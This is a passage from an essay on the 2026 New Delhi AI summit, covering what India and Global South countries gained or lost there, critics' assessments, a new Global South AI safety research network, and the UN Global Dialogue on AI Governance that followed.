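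He also doubted that any declaration would change what India does at home. During its G20 presidency, India promoted a framework for digital public infrastructure, such as identity and payment systems, that included commitments on human rights and transparency. It then passed a data protection law that lets the government exempt public bodies and, according to transparency activists, fundamentally weakens the right to information. This record is a good reason to judge the New Delhi initiatives by later laws and budgets.

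### What India gained by hosting

The summit's agenda supports a favourable view of it. Narayanan and Danish (2026) judge that the summit put developing countries' needs at its heart. Their policy brief, *Leading Global Artificial Intelligence Governance from Outcomes to Impact*, was written for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of those countries. The main business in New Delhi was affordable computing, local languages and jobs, a large change from Bletchley Park, where equity came last among the chair's ideas for future work. India was also not the only developing country involved in the preparations, as Rwanda co-chaired the working group on skills.

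Supporters can also respond to the criticism that the summit was a trade fair by arguing that a government without computing power has little to govern or bargain with, and that in most developing countries the money for data centres has to come from abroad. Inter-American Dialogue's *AI in the Global South*, a debrief with two Brazilian officials, presented the summit as a shift towards a stronger voice for emerging economies. Narayanan and Danish wanted the United Nations to build on the summit's momentum and make the many separate AI processes consistent and fair to the Global South.

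Sinha accepts that the New Delhi summit succeeded as a trade event, and criticises it for that. Writing while the summit was under way, he argued that India had reduced democratisation to better access to data and infrastructure for domestic companies, and that combining this with American-style deregulation would mainly benefit a handful of large firms. He had hoped the summits would become something like the UN climate conferences, where governments negotiate from evidence and add to their commitments each year. He thought India could have led a group of middle powers that pooled resources and shared markets to reduce their dependence on the United States and China. He did see value in one request, that companies share data on how people use AI and improve their models in more languages.

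Research ICT Africa's assessment, published after the declaration, supports his point about the middle powers. The organisation credits India with winning wider support from a more representative group of countries, but finds the commitments "minimal and operationally thin" and notes that no new coalition of middle powers came out of the summit. The Paris summit, despite its faults, had produced a coalition on the environmental effects of AI with 91 partners. Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation* summarises a similar argument by Marília Maciel. She thinks that India broadened the discussion, but that many of its priorities ended up in working groups and voluntary schemes, and that the summit largely sidelined the UN's own work on AI.

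Gillwald (2026), in *From Davos to New Delhi, Rupture of Global Order Tests AI Governance*, explains why this tends to happen to hosts from the South. Her example is South Africa, which led the G20 in 2025 and wanted to make equality and solidarity central to its work on AI and data. The host could choose those themes, but a ministerial declaration needed everyone's agreement. Several working groups never reached agreement, and South Africa had to settle for weaker statements issued in the chair's name. India got its declaration in New Delhi, with American and Chinese support, but the result was much the same because it left out anything a major power would refuse.

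Global Majority countries also wanted different things. *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit* (Dias, 2026) reports that Brazil came to argue for digital sovereignty and multilateral decision-making, and that President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva attacked the concentration of power in big technology companies. India spent the week attracting investment from those companies. On the summit's margins, it also joined Pax Silica, an American-led pact on AI and semiconductor supply chains, according to CircleID's *AI the squandered opportunity in India*. India, itself a Global Majority country, had a great deal of influence as host but used much of it to advance its own interests.

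### Safety as a concern of the South

By the New Delhi summit, "safety" had become one working group among seven. The researchers who launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI on the summit's last scheduled afternoon disagree that rich countries worry about safety while poor countries want impact.

Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) records Aneja's case for the network at its launch. Aneja argued that companies and governments across the Global South are rapidly putting AI into critical sectors, though institutions there often have little capacity to check these systems. Deep inequality means that mistakes fall hardest on people with the least power to complain. Organisations from these countries also remain underrepresented in safety work. On this view, the more India's push for adoption succeeds, the more testing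 the adopting countries will need.

Research ICT Africa also wants this kind of safety agenda, with developers accountable from design through monitoring after release. It criticizes global discussions for concentrating on frontier risks and neglecting harms already common in its region, such as targeted hate, discrimination and damage to elections.

Frontier risks matter to these countries as well. *Reinforcements & Learning* (2026), the agenda for the Global Network Initiative and CCG's convention in Delhi, included a session on countries that have to manage such risks without the testing capacity or technical resources of the leading states. India and all of Africa had been missing from the Bletchley Park statement on testing. Testing capacity is therefore another AI resource that only a few countries have, and a summit devoted to sharing resources could have made it a priority.

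The summit addressed AI safety only weakly. The governments wrote that "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" was the foundation for trust and economic benefit, and they set up the Trusted AI Commons. They made no concrete commitment to regulate, and Dawn reported criticism that the text was too generic to protect the public. Safety and impact are compatible aims, but they compete for a summit's time and its few firm promises. India's own AI guidelines, which Sinha describes as about as light as regulation can be, suggest that its government would put impact first. The new network can study models and publish its findings, but it cannot make a company fix a model.

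### After New Delhi

The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Secretary-General António Guterres said that it "gives every country a seat at the table", as quoted in ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries, more than 3,000 participants and 60 ministers. Hickok, Kakkar and Pielemeier (2026), in *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas*, put attendance at over 2,000. Far more governments took part than had endorsed any of the summit declarations. El Salvador's permanent representative to the UN was one of the co-chairs.

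The Dialogue covered both safety and development under four themes: the opportunities of AI, gaps in access and capacity, safety and trustworthiness, and human rights. Delegates began with a preliminary report from the UN's new scientific panel on AI. According to Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, both the panel and the delegates acknowledged that AI's capabilities were improving faster than methods for managing its risks. The agenda also included the concentration of power in a few companies and the limited capacity of Global South countries.

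However, the Dialogue produced a summary by the co-chairs, the same kind of document that Gillwald considers a sign of failure at the G20. Although every country had a seat, none took on an obligation. Civil society groups from the South were also dissatisfied. In a joint statement that CIPESA published, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance warned that current approaches to AI development could deepen existing inequalities.

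China is offering developing countries another forum, the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which it proposed in July 2025. A year later, in Shanghai, President Xi Jinping presented China as the champion of a new global AI order, according to Dawn's *Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order* (2026). In September, Ishaq Dar, the foreign minister of Jahangir's home country, Pakistan, welcomed the UN Dialogue and backed a China-led initiative for AI cooperation, as Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reported. He also called for human control over AI and warned about misinformation and cyberattacks, some of the same concerns that were on the agenda at Bletchley Park, where Pakistan was not represented.

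The same month, the BRICS group of emerging economies, chaired by India, called for a greater Global South role in AI governance. The Express Tribune's *BRICS pushes for AI cooperation, digital sovereignty* (2026) reports that the group also promoted open-source models and shared infrastructure. India works with Brazil and China in BRICS and with the United States in Pax Silica. In November, The Express Tribune's *AI must not deepen inequality* (2026) still described Global South states as outside AI governance.

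The next summit is due in Geneva in 2027. Switzerland's role as host was confirmed only in New Delhi, and Hickok and colleagues fear that fewer researchers and campaigners from the Global Majority will come unless the organisers make a dedicated effort to include them. A Swiss ambassador, Thomas Schneider, was on the programme for the opening panel of GNI and CCG's convention, which gave the next host an early chance to hear the complaints. The United Arab Emirates has announced that it will co-host in 2027 and host the 2028 summit alone, though this was still unconfirmed in March.
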